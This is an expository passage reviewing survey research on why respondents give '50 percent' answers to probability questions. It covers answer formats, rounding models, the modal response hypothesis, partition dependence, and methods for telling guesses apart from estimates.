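Online surveys make it easy to show every respondent a scale. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked a nationally representative Dutch sample for the chances of dying, getting the flu and experiencing other health-related events. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of three answer formats. One group typed a number in answer to an open question. Another clicked on a line from 0 to 100 percent. The third used the same line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked, making it easier to pick an exact value.

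Both kinds of line reduced the use of 50, especially among less numerate respondents, and also reduced the use of 0 and 100. The phrase "fifty-fifty" can't explain the drop in 0s and 100s, since people don't use it to mean either number. A line probably has the more general effect of making it as easy to answer 7 or 62 as to give a round number.

Part of the reduction may come from the difficulty of placing a slider precisely. *Touching beliefs*, which compared a touchscreen slider with answers given in beans, points out that a person who wants to answer 50 on a slider may stop at 49 by mistake. The study therefore counts slider answers within 2.5 percentage points of a focal answer as focal too. Without some such allowance, an imprecise slider could make most 50s disappear even if people still meant to answer 50.

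The new numbers may contain no more information than the 50s they replace. In the earlier example, 90 people say 5 percent and 10 people have no idea. If those ten click at random along a line, their answers will average about 50, and the group average will still be about 9.5 percent. The blip at 50 disappears from the chart, but the average has the same error as before, which is now harder to find.

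Bruine de Bruin and Carman compared the stated probabilities with people's health behaviour and outcomes. The correlations were significant for all three methods, and where the methods differed, the visual scales seemed to do slightly better. This is some evidence against random clicking, because random answers from the people who would otherwise have said 50 should have weakened the correlations. But a correlation only shows whether people with higher risks give higher numbers. It would be the same if everyone overstated their risk by 20 percentage points.

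Both numerate and less numerate respondents rated the survey highest when it used the plain line. That is a good reason to use one, since it takes little effort and people who dislike a survey may not finish it.

But scales can make answers worse in other ways. Riege, Sulutvedt and Teigen (2014), in *Format dependent probabilities*, gave 30 students in Oslo ten problems with four or five possible outcomes each, such as the kinds of government that might follow Norway's 2013 election. The probabilities for each problem should add up to 100 percent. Some students came up with their own numbers, and others chose from a scale of numbers from 0 to 100 percent beside each outcome. The estimates added up to 100 percent in 53 percent of the problems without the scale, but in only 15 percent with it. For problems with five outcomes, the average total was 123 percent without the scale and 193 percent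 with it.

The researchers also tracked the students' eyes. Students without a scale looked back and forth between the outcomes about twice as often as those with one, and spent 76 seconds on each problem instead of 56. They seem to have compared the outcomes, while students with a scale tended to judge each outcome on its own. The study was small and did not count 50s. Most surveys also ask about one event at a time, and people make fewer mistakes of this kind when there are only two outcomes. Still, a scale that keeps people from thinking "fifty-fifty" may also lead them to think less about the alternatives.

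Some guesses would remain even if nobody answered 50. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found that in surveys about stock market returns, 50s made up at most 70 percent of the answers identifiable as uninformative. The rest were mostly other round numbers, which researchers tend to accept because they look like estimates.

### Asking how many

A question can also avoid percentages by asking for a count. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* describes three experiments in which college students answered 40 two-choice general-knowledge questions and judged how likely they were to be right. Some gave a probability, while others said how many they would get right out of 100 questions about which they felt equally certain. The second group tended to give lower numbers and claimed complete certainty less often, so asking for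 a count can affect the top of the scale as well as the middle.

Schlag and Tremewan's *Simple Belief Elicitation* (2020) compared asking for a count with asking for a probability when money was at stake. Participants first played a game in which option A paid €2 for certain, while option B paid €3 if the player's partner also chose B and nothing otherwise. They then stated their beliefs about what others had chosen. In one group of 84, each person guessed how many of 20 randomly chosen participants had picked B, and won €2 for an exactly correct guess.

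Another 84 people stated the chance that one randomly chosen participant had picked B, under a payment rule from the economist Edi Karni. The computer draws a number from 0 to 100. If the number is lower than the player's stated chance, the player wins €2 if the chosen participant picked B. If it is higher, the player gets a lottery ticket with that percent chance of winning €2. Under this rule, players do best by stating the chance they believe. If someone believes the chance is 70 percent but says 50, and the computer draws 60, they get a lottery ticket with a 60 percent chance of winning instead of a bet they think has a 70 percent chance.

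Of the people who stated a chance, 27 percent said exactly 50, but only 5 percent of those who guessed a count said 10 out of 20. The lower precision of a count can't account for this difference. Suppose a player thinks each of the 20 people independently has a probability p of having picked B. Guessing 11 is more likely to be right than guessing 10 if (10/11) × p/(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means that p is above 11/21. Similarly, 10 is better than 9 if p is above 10/21. So 10 is the best guess when p is between 47.6 and 52.4 percent. Most of the stated percentages were about as coarse, since 88 percent of the people who stated a chance gave a multiple of five.

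Confusion seems to explain many of the 50s under Karni's rule. People took an average of 162 seconds to read the instructions and answer, compared with 56 seconds for the count, and rated their own understanding at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 6.7. Everyone also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Under Karni's rule, 45 percent of those who solved none of the puzzles said 50, compared with 22 percent of those who solved at least one. Schlag and Tremewan suggest that confused people choose the middle value. These 50s have a different cause from those produced by the phrase "fifty-fifty", because a person can have a clear opinion about the other players and still not understand how to report it.

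The participants also saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, without knowing which. One urn held 90 percent purple balls and 10 percent green, and the other held the reverse. The chance that another ball from the same urn would match the first was 82 percent. This time 33 percent of participants said 50 under Karni's rule, and 21 percent guessed 10 out of 20 when asked for a count. This gap is smaller, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. Some of these 50s may have been sincere mistakes, since anyone who ignores the colour of the first ball will conclude that the two colours are equally likely.

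The two groups also had different instructions and incentives, so the experiment does not show that asking for a count reduced the number of 50s. By my calculation, a player who thinks each person has a 70 percent chance of having picked B, but gives the middle answer to save effort, loses about 4 cents on average under Karni's rule. With the count, the middle answer lowers the player's chance of winning €2 from 19 percent to 3 percent, an average loss of about 32 cents. People may have avoided the middle answer partly because it cost them more.

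The counts were also no more accurate than the stated probabilities in the game. On average, the counts were 26 percentage points away from the share of people who had picked B, compared with 24 points for the probabilities, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The counts did somewhat better with the urns, where 37 percent of people guessed 16, 17 or 18 and 25 percent gave a probability in the corresponding range, but that difference could also be due to chance.

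The missing 50s are also hard to interpret because a player could know equally little both times and still give different answers. A player who has no idea what the others did might treat every possible share of B choices as equally likely, which is the flat Beta(1,1) belief from earlier. Under Karni's rule, only the average of that belief matters, so the player should say 50. For the count, every number from 0 to 20 has the same 1 in 21 chance of being right, so a guess of 3, or 15 percent, is as good as a guess of 10, or 50 percent.

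## How a vague belief becomes a 50

Someone who suspects that a risk is small but is not confident may still answer 50. Researchers have offered three explanations. People may report the value that seems most likely to them and default to 50 when no value stands out. They may round their estimate to 50. Or they may start from an even split between the possibilities and adjust too little.

### Reporting the most likely value

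Finding the average of a vague belief takes some work. Hudomiet and Willis assume that survey respondents skip this work and report the value they consider most likely (the mode). They call this assumption the modal response hypothesis. It develops an earlier proposal by Lillard and Willis.

Imagine that an interviewer asks a woman for her chance of living to 80. She thinks of four people like herself, three of whom lived that long. If she started from the flat distribution, Beta(1,1), her belief is now Beta(4,2). Its average is 4/6, or 67 percent, but its mode is

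(α − 1)/(α + β − 2) = 3/4,

or 75 percent. This is just the share of survivors among the people she thought of, so she can report it without knowing any statistics.

The formula works only when α and β are both above 1, so that the curve has a single peak between 0 and 100 percent. If only α is above 1, the curve rises throughout and the most likely value is 100 percent. If only β is above 1, the curve falls throughout and the most likely value is 0. When both are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with a peak at each end. Hudomiet and Willis assume that a person with such a curve says 50 to show that they are very unsure.

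The sum α + β measures how precise the belief is. The table shows what the hypothesis predicts for four people who each have an average belief of 10 percent.

| Precision (α + β) | Belief | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(10, 90) | 9 percent |
| 20 | Beta(2, 18) | 6 percent |
| 5 | Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 0 percent |
| 0.8 | Beta(0.08, 0.72) | 50 percent |

The last person's average is 0.08/0.8, or 10 percent, like everyone else's. But α (0.08) and β (0.72) are both below 1, so the predicted answer is 50. Whenever precision (α + β) is below 1, α and β must both be below 1, so the predicted answer is 50 whatever the average.

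I find the last row hard to believe. Beta(0.08, 0.72) has about 80 percent of its weight on chances below 10 percent and only 2 percent on chances above 90 percent. The curve is technically U-shaped because it turns up at the right-hand end, but a person with this belief is fairly confident that the event is unlikely. Lillard and Willis's original version makes a more sensible prediction, which is that people with a lopsided U report the higher end (here, 0) and say 50 only if they can't tell which end is higher.

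Evidence can't produce a U-shaped belief in someone who starts from the flat distribution, because each observation adds to α or β, so neither can fall below 1. Hudomiet and Willis accept this and use the U-shaped curves for people who know too little to form an evidence-based judgment. The curve is therefore a convenient label for having no idea, and its link to an answer of 50 is an assumption.

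#### Tests against sunshine and survival

Lillard and Willis tested their version with a survey question about the chance that tomorrow would be sunny. Sunshine varies by place and month, but place and month should have little to do with how well people handle probabilities. They grouped the answers by place and month and used each group's average answer as its typical belief. As they had predicted, 50s were most common where the average was near 50, while 0s became rarer and 100s more common as the average rose.

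This is weak support for the hypothesis. The averages came from the same answers they were supposed to explain, and some groups may have had only three people. A group where most people say 100 can't have a low average, whatever the reason for their answers. Rounding would also produce the most 50s where people's beliefs are close to 50.

Hudomiet and Willis had a better test because they could compare the answers 13,038 people gave to the survival question in 2002 with who was still alive in 2010. Their model assumes that the risk of death rises exponentially with age and that some people are frailer than others. They fitted one version in which people report the mode of their beliefs, or 50 when there isn't one, and another in which people report the mean.

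About 25 percent of the modal version's simulated answers were 50, and about 10 percent each were 0 and 100, much like the real answers. The version based on averages could not reproduce these spikes. But the modal version has an advantage in this comparison, because its estimates of precision come mainly from how many focal answers people gave. Fitting it can lower the estimated precision until the spikes are about the right size.

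The data on deaths are more informative. Both versions matched actual eight-year survival well up to about age 84, after which people were too optimistic. At age 90, about 20 percent of people survived another eight years, while the average belief was 45 percent in the modal version and 55 percent in the other. So the modal version removed 10 points of a 35-point error. Hudomiet and Willis can't say whether the rest is real optimism or a fault in the measurements.

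The modal version was also more accurate about what affects survival. Smoking lowered the actual chance of living from 75 to 95 by about 13 percentage points. It lowered the estimated belief by 3.5 points in the modal version and by 2 points in the other version. Both figures are far too low, but the modal version's is closer because it doesn't treat every 50 as a literal 50 percent probability. Any model that discounts some of the 50s should have a similar advantage when the event is unlikely. Hudomiet and Willis acknowledge that other models of focal answers might do equally well.

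Their estimates suggest that most people's beliefs about survival are vague. The median precision was about 7, what someone would have after starting from the flat distribution and seeing five similar people live or die. A quarter of respondents had a precision of about 1.6 or less, low enough that they would always give a focal answer. A tenth had a precision of 0.4 or less and would always say 50.

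These lowest figures depend heavily on the assumed spread of precision across people. Hudomiet and Willis concede that perhaps nobody has a U-shaped belief and all the vague 50s come from flat ones. That would remove the most surprising prediction, that a person who says 50 may hold a belief of 10 percent, because a flat belief averages 50 percent. Under the hypothesis, people who say 50 should also have wider ranges in mind than people who say 15, but Manski and Molinari asked for ranges in another survey and found no strong pattern of that kind.

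### Rounding

A person with a fairly clear belief may say 50 because they round. How much we can learn from the answer depends on how coarsely they round, which a single 50 doesn't show. In 2010 Manski and Molinari proposed looking at the person's answers to other questions in the same survey. Someone who says 40 or 70 elsewhere evidently uses multiples of ten, so their 50 probably means 45 to 55. Someone who also says 35 or 65 may be rounding to the nearest five, in which case their 50 means 47.5 to 52.5. If a person uses only 0, 50 and 100, their 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75.

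Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, applied this idea to seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, from 2002 to 2014. Respondents gave an average of 107 answers each, enough to see whether people round differently in different parts of the scale. About half of them rounded less near the ends than in the middle, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. This makes sense because a 5 percent risk is five times as high as a 1 percent risk, while few people would care about the difference between 46 and 50 percent.

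They therefore infer one rounding habit for answers from 25 to 75 and another for answers nearer the ends. For example, a respondent might answer four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. These answers show rounding to the nearest five near the ends and to the nearest ten in the middle. If this person also says 50, the new method places the belief between 45 and 55. Manski and Molinari's earlier method would have taken the 5 and the 85 as evidence of rounding to the nearest five across the whole scale, and placed the belief between 47.5 and 52.5.

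Rounding seems to be a habit. When Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents into seven categories by how finely they answered, about 80 percent stayed in the same category or moved to the next one between successive waves. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less, and people over 80 rounded more than people in their fifties.

Coarse rounding can exaggerate or hide differences between beliefs. If people round to the nearest 25, a belief of 37 percent becomes 25 and a belief of 38 percent becomes 50, while beliefs of 40 and 60 percent both become 50. A researcher who took these answers literally might conclude that people with the same expectations behave differently, when their expectations actually differed.

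#### Too many 50s for ordinary rounding

On questions about the economy, the figures in Giustinelli and colleagues' paper imply that about 60 percent of people round their mid-scale answers to the nearest ten. About 10 percent round to the nearest 25, and 13 percent give no mid-scale answer except 50. If so, most people who say 50 mean something between 45 and 55.

But rounding to the nearest ten can't explain how common 50s are. When the survey asked people for their chance of living to 75, 22 percent said 50. Only 12 percent answered 30, 40, 60 or 70, an average of 3 percent for each. It is unlikely that seven times as many people believe their chance is between 45 and 55 as between 35 and 45. Some people who usually round to tens must be rounding much more coarsely when they say 50, or not rounding at all.

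A method based on habits will miss this. Someone may give a 30 percent chance of losing their job, which they know a good deal about, and answer 50 for a question about the stock market because they have no idea. The method would place their belief about the stock market between 45 and 55, although they may not have one. Giustinelli and colleagues note that the answers don't show whether people round to keep things simple or because they have only partial knowledge. Their intervals are still correct if they contain the whole range of a vague belief, but the range of a very vague belief won't fit between 45 and 55.

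Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, used a question format that made it possible to measure rounding separately for each question. On every question, a substantial share of the answers were very coarsely rounded, including most of the 50s and many other multiples of ten. So a person who says 40 may sometimes mean a wider range than 35 to 45.

Even so, many 50s depend on what the question asks. In the 2014 wave, 34 percent of respondents said 50 when asked the chance that the stock market would be higher in a year, but only 15 percent did when asked the chance that it would rise by 20 percent. Someone with no idea could have said 50 both times. The comparison is imperfect because fewer people were asked the second question and they were less likely to refuse to answer, so they may have known more about the stock market.

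#### Allowing for 50s that are not rounded beliefs

Kristin Kleinjans and Arthur van Soest allowed for both kinds of 50 in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*. In their model, a respondent first refuses to answer, says 50 without regard to any belief, or decides to report a belief. Those who report a belief then round it to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. In simplified notation, the chance of an answer of 50 is

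P(50) = f + Σ rₖ × P(belief within k/2 points of 50).

Here rₖ is the chance that the respondent reports their belief rounded to the nearest k, and the sum covers the five kinds of rounding. The term f is the chance that the respondent answers 50 regardless of their belief, which could be anything from 0 to 100.

The model uses the spikes at 0 and 100 to separate the two kinds of 50. People who round to the nearest 50 report beliefs below 25 as 0 and beliefs above 75 as 100. If beliefs were evenly spread, 0 and 100 would each be half as common as 50 among these people's answers. A large spike at 50 with only small ones at 0 and 100 therefore suggests that many of the 50s are not rounded beliefs.

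The table compares the share of respondents who said 50 with the model's estimate of f in the latest wave for each question. The last column shows the estimate divided by the share.

| Question | Said 50 | Estimated 50s unrelated to belief | Share of all 50s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave $10,000 or more to heirs | 6.7% | 0.05% | under 1% |
| Receive an inheritance within ten years | 3.9% | 0.5% | 14% |
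| Work full time past 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 31% |
| Have health problems that limit work within ten years | 31.8% | 22.1% | 70% |

These figures suggest that rounding explains only about two thirds of the 50s on the question about working past 62, although Kleinjans and van Soest conclude that it explains almost all of them. On the health question, they estimate that nobody rounded to the nearest 50 and that most 50s were unrelated to the respondent's belief.

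Their results also suggest that these 50s are a polite way of not answering. People who tended to refuse to answer a question also tended to give such a 50, with correlations between the two tendencies from 0.48 to 0.97. On the health question, college graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to give such a 50 than otherwise similar people who had only finished high school.

The estimates depend on the assumption that people's true beliefs follow a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100, whose centre varies with things like age and health. If unusually many people sincerely believe the chance is about 50 percent, the model will count many of their considered 50s as unrelated to belief. This could easily happen with the health question, since many workers in their fifties may think they are about as likely as not to develop a health problem that limits their work.

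A later version, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, covers six questions, including living to 75 and the stock market. On only some of them, it again attributes a noticeable share of the 50s to something other than rounding. The estimated spread of beliefs in the population changed little after adjustment for these 50s, rounding and refusals. That is reassuring for anyone describing a population, but it doesn't help interpret one person's 50.

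### Starting from an even split

In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich argued that people begin by giving every possibility they have in mind the same chance, then adjust too little for what they know. This starting point resembles the principle of indifference, but Fox and Rottenstreich were describing how people judge chances, not how they should.

The starting point depends on how many possibilities a person has in mind, which can depend on how the question is worded. Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, so the starting point is 1/2. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and a starting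 point of 1/7. Apart from ties, the two questions are about the same event. Across four studies, people's answers leaned towards the starting point their wording suggested, an effect known as partition dependence.

We can write the adjustment as a weighted average:

reported = λ × estimate + (1 − λ) × default.

The default is the starting point, and λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to their own estimate. Suppose you have seen a forecast of a cool Sunday and would estimate a 10 percent chance that it will be the hottest day. If λ is 0.5, your answer to the first wording will be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50, or 30 percent, and your answer to the second will be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14.3, or about 12 percent.

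| Weight on your estimate (λ) | Answer with two possibilities | Answer with seven possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 14% |

A researcher can't work out λ from a single answer of 30 percent, because someone who fully trusts an estimate of 30 percent would give the same answer. But a researcher can work it out by giving the two wordings to similar groups. If the groups average 30 and 12 percent, their answers differ by 18 points, while the defaults differ by about 36. The answers are therefore about halfway between the default and the underlying estimate, so λ is about 0.5 and the estimate is about 10 percent. This assumes that everyone accepts the list of possibilities the wording suggests, but some people who read the second question will still think only of "Sunday" and "not Sunday".

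#### Doubting one's own reasoning

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied why people stay close to a default. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's doubt about whether they have found the best answer to a problem, which is different from doubt about the event. You could know exactly how many balls of each colour an urn contains and still not be sure how to calculate the chance you need.

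Enke and Graeber ran experiments in which participants chose between gambles, revised beliefs after receiving new information or forecast economic variables. They asked participants how certain they were about their decisions. Less certain participants gave answers that varied less with the true probabilities and stayed closer to an intermediate value. Making the problems more complex had a similar effect. In terms of the formula, people seem to put less weight on an estimate when they don't trust the reasoning behind it.

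This could explain some of the mistakes in Schlag and Tremewan's experiment with two urns, where the correct answer was 82 percent. A participant who worked out 82 but gave it a weight of 0.5 would have said 66. A third of participants said 50 when asked for a probability, and they would have either given their calculation no weight or never made one.

Random mistakes may also move average answers towards the middle, even if nobody starts from a default. If the true chance is 3 percent, a careless respondent can be too low by at most 3 points but too high by as much as 97, so random mistakes tend to raise the average. People who feel less certain may make more of these mistakes.

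Alternatively, some people may answer 50 while the rest don't adjust at all. If half of a group says 10 percent and the other half says 50, the average is 30, just as it would be if everyone had moved halfway from 50 to 10. A researcher who reports only averages can't distinguish these cases, but a chart of individual answers would show spikes at 10 and 50 in the first and a cluster around 30 in the second.

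The formula alone does not explain why so many people say exactly 50. With a default of 50 and an estimate of 10, the result is 50 − 40λ, which is exactly 50 only if λ is 0. However, someone who rounds to the nearest ten will say 50 if λ is below 0.125, and someone who rounds to the nearest 50 will say it if λ is below 0.625. The pull towards a default and coarse rounding can therefore together produce many 50s from people whose own estimates are low, even if neither would do so alone.

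### What changes when the question changes

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens to 50s when a question has more possible outcomes, when people know more, or when the event is further away.

Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might have an average belief of 1/7, or 14 percent, that Sunday will be the hottest day. Rounding to the nearest 10, 25 or 50 would turn this into 10, 25 or 0, but never 50. Under the modal response hypothesis, they will say 50 if their belief is vague enough, however the question is worded. If they start from an even split, they will say 50 when the wording suggests two possibilities and 14 when it suggests seven. Fox and Rottenstreich's results therefore favour the even-split explanation for questions like this one. Rewording can't reveal much when only two outcomes are possible, because the default is then 1/2 anyway.

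The modal response hypothesis predicts that answers will jump suddenly as people learn more. If someone's belief becomes more precise while its average stays at 10 percent, their answer should go from 50 to 0, then to about 6, and finally approach 10. Under the formula with λ, the answer should fall steadily from 50 to 10 as they come to trust their estimate. If people round out of habit, their answers should change little. If they round because they are unsure, their answers should become more precise, but a belief of 10 percent should never produce a 50.

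Researchers could test this by giving people information in small steps and asking for a new answer after each one. A large number of 0s partway through would support the modal response hypothesis, and a gradual decline would support the pull towards a default. Comparing respondents by education is a poorer test because all three explanations can account for fewer 50s among more educated people, who may have more precise beliefs, round less and trust their own reasoning more.

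A longer time horizon can change both what people believe and how sure they are. Suppose an event has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years. Its chance over ten years is about 18 percent. Someone who knows this and rounds to the nearest ten will say 0 for one year and 20 for ten, while someone who rounds to the nearest 50 will say 0 for both. If people also trust their reasoning less over ten years, the default will have more influence on their answers. With a default of 50, and the weight on their own estimate (λ) falling from 0.7 for one year to 0.5 for ten, they will say about 16 and 34 percent.

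The modal response hypothesis predicts more 50s over longer horizons only if beliefs also become vaguer. Hudomiet and Willis found the opposite for beliefs about survival. Their estimates imply that adding ten years to the horizon would more than double the precision of a 65-year-old's belief. This result is hard to interpret because the target age jumped at certain birthdays. A person of 69 gave the chance of living to 80, 11 years away, while a person of 70 gave the chance of living to 85, 15 years away. Without such jumps, however, the data could not separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of being younger.

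Answers of 50 from very old respondents are hard to explain by rounding alone. When people over 84 were asked their chance of living to 100, 16 percent of the answers were 50. Even someone who rounds to the nearest 50 would give that answer only if they believed the chance was at least 25 percent, which is far too optimistic for most people that age. Some probably were that optimistic. Others may have had beliefs too vague to report, or may have thought only that they would either live that long or not.

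## How researchers separate guesses from estimates

The simplest way to learn why an 87-year-old gives a 50 percent chance of living to 100 is to ask. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study do this after some of the survey's questions. In the 2020 questionnaire (HRS 2020), they ask anyone who answers exactly 50 about reaching a given age whether they think they are about as likely to die before that age as to reach it, or are "just unsure about the chances." People who say 50 about working full time after 62 get a similar question.

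Hudomiet and Willis report that about two thirds of the people asked the survival follow-up question said they were just unsure. The share was similar for the stock market. Gouret reports that in the 2008 wave, 3,399 of 15,727 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that shares would be worth more in a year, and 2,124 of them (62 percent) then said they were unsure. Another 2,998 respondents had initially answered "don't know." Counting the 2,124 unsure respondents as don't-knows raises the share without an estimate from 19 to 33 percent.

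But both replies can be true of the same person. Someone who has studied the polls for a week can think two candidates equally likely to win and still be unsure about the chances. Someone who guessed may also choose "equally likely" because it sounds more thoughtful. A bigger problem is that interviewers ask the question only of people who said 50. If two thirds of the people who said 40 would also call themselves unsure, the result would not be specific to 50.

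Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. They then asked every respondent whether the answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. People who answered 50 were more likely than others to say they did not know.

This also helps explain why people with less education and weaker numeracy say 50 more often. They used it more because they more often said they didn't know the chances. That suggests they lacked an estimate rather than simply preferring round numbers, although people who struggle with percentages may also say they don't know.

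People can be wrong about how good their own estimates are, so Bruine de Bruin and Carman compared the numbers with facts about health. Answers that people explained as "don't know" were less closely related to their age, their diseases and their visits to specialists, so these answers do seem to be less informative. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because answers that are mostly the same number vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

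### Checking a 50 against the person's other answers

Gouret's method identifies guesses without relying on people to admit them. It uses the Survey of Economic Expectations, an American telephone survey that asked about the stock market between July 1999 and March 2001. Respondents imagined putting $1,000 into a mutual fund. They gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later, then the percent chance that its value would exceed each of four thresholds.

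Suppose a respondent says the lowest amount the fund could be worth is $600 and the highest is $1,100. The midpoint is $850, and for midpoints below $900 the interviewer first asks for the chance that the fund will be worth more than $500. Someone who thinks the fund can't fall below $600 should be certain it will be worth more than $500. But people use "lowest" loosely, so Gouret allows up to a 10 percent chance of a value at or below the stated minimum. The answer should therefore be between 90 and 100 percent.

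| Chance of more than $500 | Distance from 90–100 percent prediction | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 to 5 points | May be broadly informative |
| 70% | 20 to 30 points | Partially informative |
| 55% | 35 to 45 points | Partially informative or uninformative |
| 50% | 40 to 50 points | Uninformative |
| 30% | 60 to 70 points | Uninformative |

The prediction is a range, so the distance is too. Gouret calls an answer uninformative if it is at least 40 points from every value in the predicted range.

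If another respondent gives a lowest amount of $900 and a highest of $1,300, the first threshold is $1,000, which lies inside that range. Any answer from 0 to 100 could be consistent with the range, so the method can't classify the response. This happened with 353 of the 1,231 people who answered all the necessary questions.

Gouret concludes that at least 65 percent of the 50s convey no information. The share was 70, 67 and 56 percent in the three waves of the survey. Altogether, 150 of the 236 answers of 50 failed the test.

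A 50 always fails when the threshold is outside the person's range and never fails when it is inside, so the 150 failures are all the 50s that Gouret could check. They show that many people say 50 even when their own earlier answers rule it out, but not how often people are guessing when 50 would be a reasonable answer.

The number of defaults among the 86 untested 50s can still be roughly estimated. Of the people whose first threshold was outside their range, 17 percent said 50, compared with 24 percent of those whose threshold was inside it. If people default equally often in both situations, about 60 of the 86, or seven in ten, were defaults as well. The other 26 may have been considered answers. The assumption of equal rates is doubtful because people with unusual ranges may also be less careful.

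Some of the answers that failed the test may have been sensible. For most of the people Gouret could test, the first threshold was $1,000, the amount invested. Someone who gave $1,000 as the lowest value may have meant that they would at least get their money back. If they thought the fund could easily end the year where it started, a 50 percent chance of more than $1,000 would be a reasonable answer, but it would still fail the test.

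Of the 240 answers that Gouret identified as uninformative, 90 were numbers other than 50. A follow-up question asked only of people who say 50 would miss those 90 answers.

Removing the failed answers strengthened the relationship between the returns people expected and the risk they perceived, both of which Gouret estimated from each person's four answers. In the 1999 wave, perceived risk explained only 11 percent of the variation in expected returns among people whose first answer Gouret could test. Removing the failed 50s raised this to 43 percent, and removing all failed answers raised it to more than 60 percent. But the test itself causes some of this increase. A person who gives a chance of 50 percent or less of exceeding $1,000 will usually have an estimated return of zero or below, so the test removes most of the people who seem to expect a loss.

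### Offering a range

A person who says 50 percent might believe only that the probability is somewhere between 30 and 70 percent, and can say so if the interviewer accepts a range. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) accepted ranges in the 2016 wave of the Health and Retirement Study. They asked people without dementia for their chance of developing it, and analysed the answers of 1,255 respondents.

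After someone gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or whether they had rounded or approximated. People who called it exact went on to the next topic. The others tried again without rounding and could give a range if they were uncertain. People who had answered "don't know" because they were unsure of the chances could also give a range, and 6.5 percent of all respondents volunteered one before the interviewer offered that option.

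| Final response | First said 50 (233 people) | First gave an answer other than 0 or 50 (816 people) | Everyone (1,255 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number exact | 27.9% | 27.1% | 34.8% |
| Had rounded, then gave a single number | 23.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| Gave a range | 47.6% | 53.9% | 46.5% |
| Unclassified | 0.9% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

People who said 50 were about as likely as everyone else to give a range. People who said 0 lower the overall figure, because 73 percent of them called their answer exact. The figure in the middle column is too high because it includes people who volunteered a range or began with "don't know". If they are left out, the paper's figures imply that between 46 and 49 percent of people who gave a number other than 0 or 50 went on to give a range, almost the same as for people who said 50.

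The ranges also had the same median width, 20 percentage points, for people who had said 50 and for those who had given other numbers. Giustinelli and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that people who say 50 tend to have especially vague beliefs.

The widths are weaker evidence than they look, because the interviewer gave examples of ranges: less than 20 percent, between 30 and 40 percent, and greater than 80 percent. In the paper's tables, 120 people gave a range of exactly 0 to 20, 63 gave 30 to 40, and 10 gave 80 to 100. Together they make up 193, or 44 percent, of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range. Some of them surely meant it, since medical estimates of the lifetime risk run from about 14 to 37 percent. But if many people just borrowed an example, the widths would look alike however vague their beliefs were.

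The ranges show that first answers are often hasty. Of these 442 people, 31 percent gave a first number that fell outside the range they gave a moment later. Of the 78 people who volunteered a range and then had to choose a number, more than 90 percent chose one inside it. They may have been more careful, but thinking of a range first may also have helped.

Of the 180 people who said they had rounded and then gave a single number, 55 had first answered 50, and only 27 answered 50 on the second try. For these people, the first 50 was often a rounded belief, as in the rounding models.

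Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari had earlier asked a similar question about how long people expected to live. Hudomiet and Willis report that roughly half of those respondents called their answers exact and the rest gave ranges with an average width of 18 points. They also point out that it isn't clear what people mean by an exact probability. The ranges were not strongly linked to answers of 50.

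### Longer horizons and repeated questions

Researchers can also look for signs of guessing in answers they already have. People usually know less about the distant future, so if 50s come from ignorance, they should be more common for events further away. The evidence for this pattern is thin. In figures that Gouret collected from the 2006 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, 24 percent of respondents answered 50 about a major depression within ten years, and 23 percent did so about the stock market one year ahead. Twenty-two percent answered 50 about living to 75, which was at least ten years away for most of those asked.

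These questions differ in subject as well as time horizon. A fair test would ask similar people about the same event over one year and over ten. Even then, more answers of 50 percent at ten years might only mean that the event's actual probability was closer to 50 percent over the longer period.

Asking the same person twice looks more promising. De Bresser (2016) compared the survival chances that members of a Dutch household panel gave in two surveys in the same month. One survey accepted any whole number from 0 to 100, and the other used a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who believes the chance is 50 percent should answer 50 in the first and 5 in the second, but someone who just picks the middle of each scale would give the same answers. A changed answer is therefore more informative than a consistent one. If a person says 50 and then 2 or 8 a few weeks later, with no news about their health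 in between, the 50 was probably not a firm estimate.

Repeated 50s over longer periods may be a habit. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* and its later version, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, both find lasting differences between people in how readily they round or answer 50 regardless of what they believe. These differences explain why some people keep answering 50 from one survey wave to the next. It would be more useful to check whether an answer changes when it should. A person who gives a 50 percent chance of living to 75 both before and after a serious heart attack may not be making an estimate.

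### Why the results seem to conflict

The "just unsure" question and Gouret's test suggest that most answers of 50 percent are guesses, while the dementia survey suggests they are no vaguer than other answers. Both can be true if many of the other answers are guesses too.

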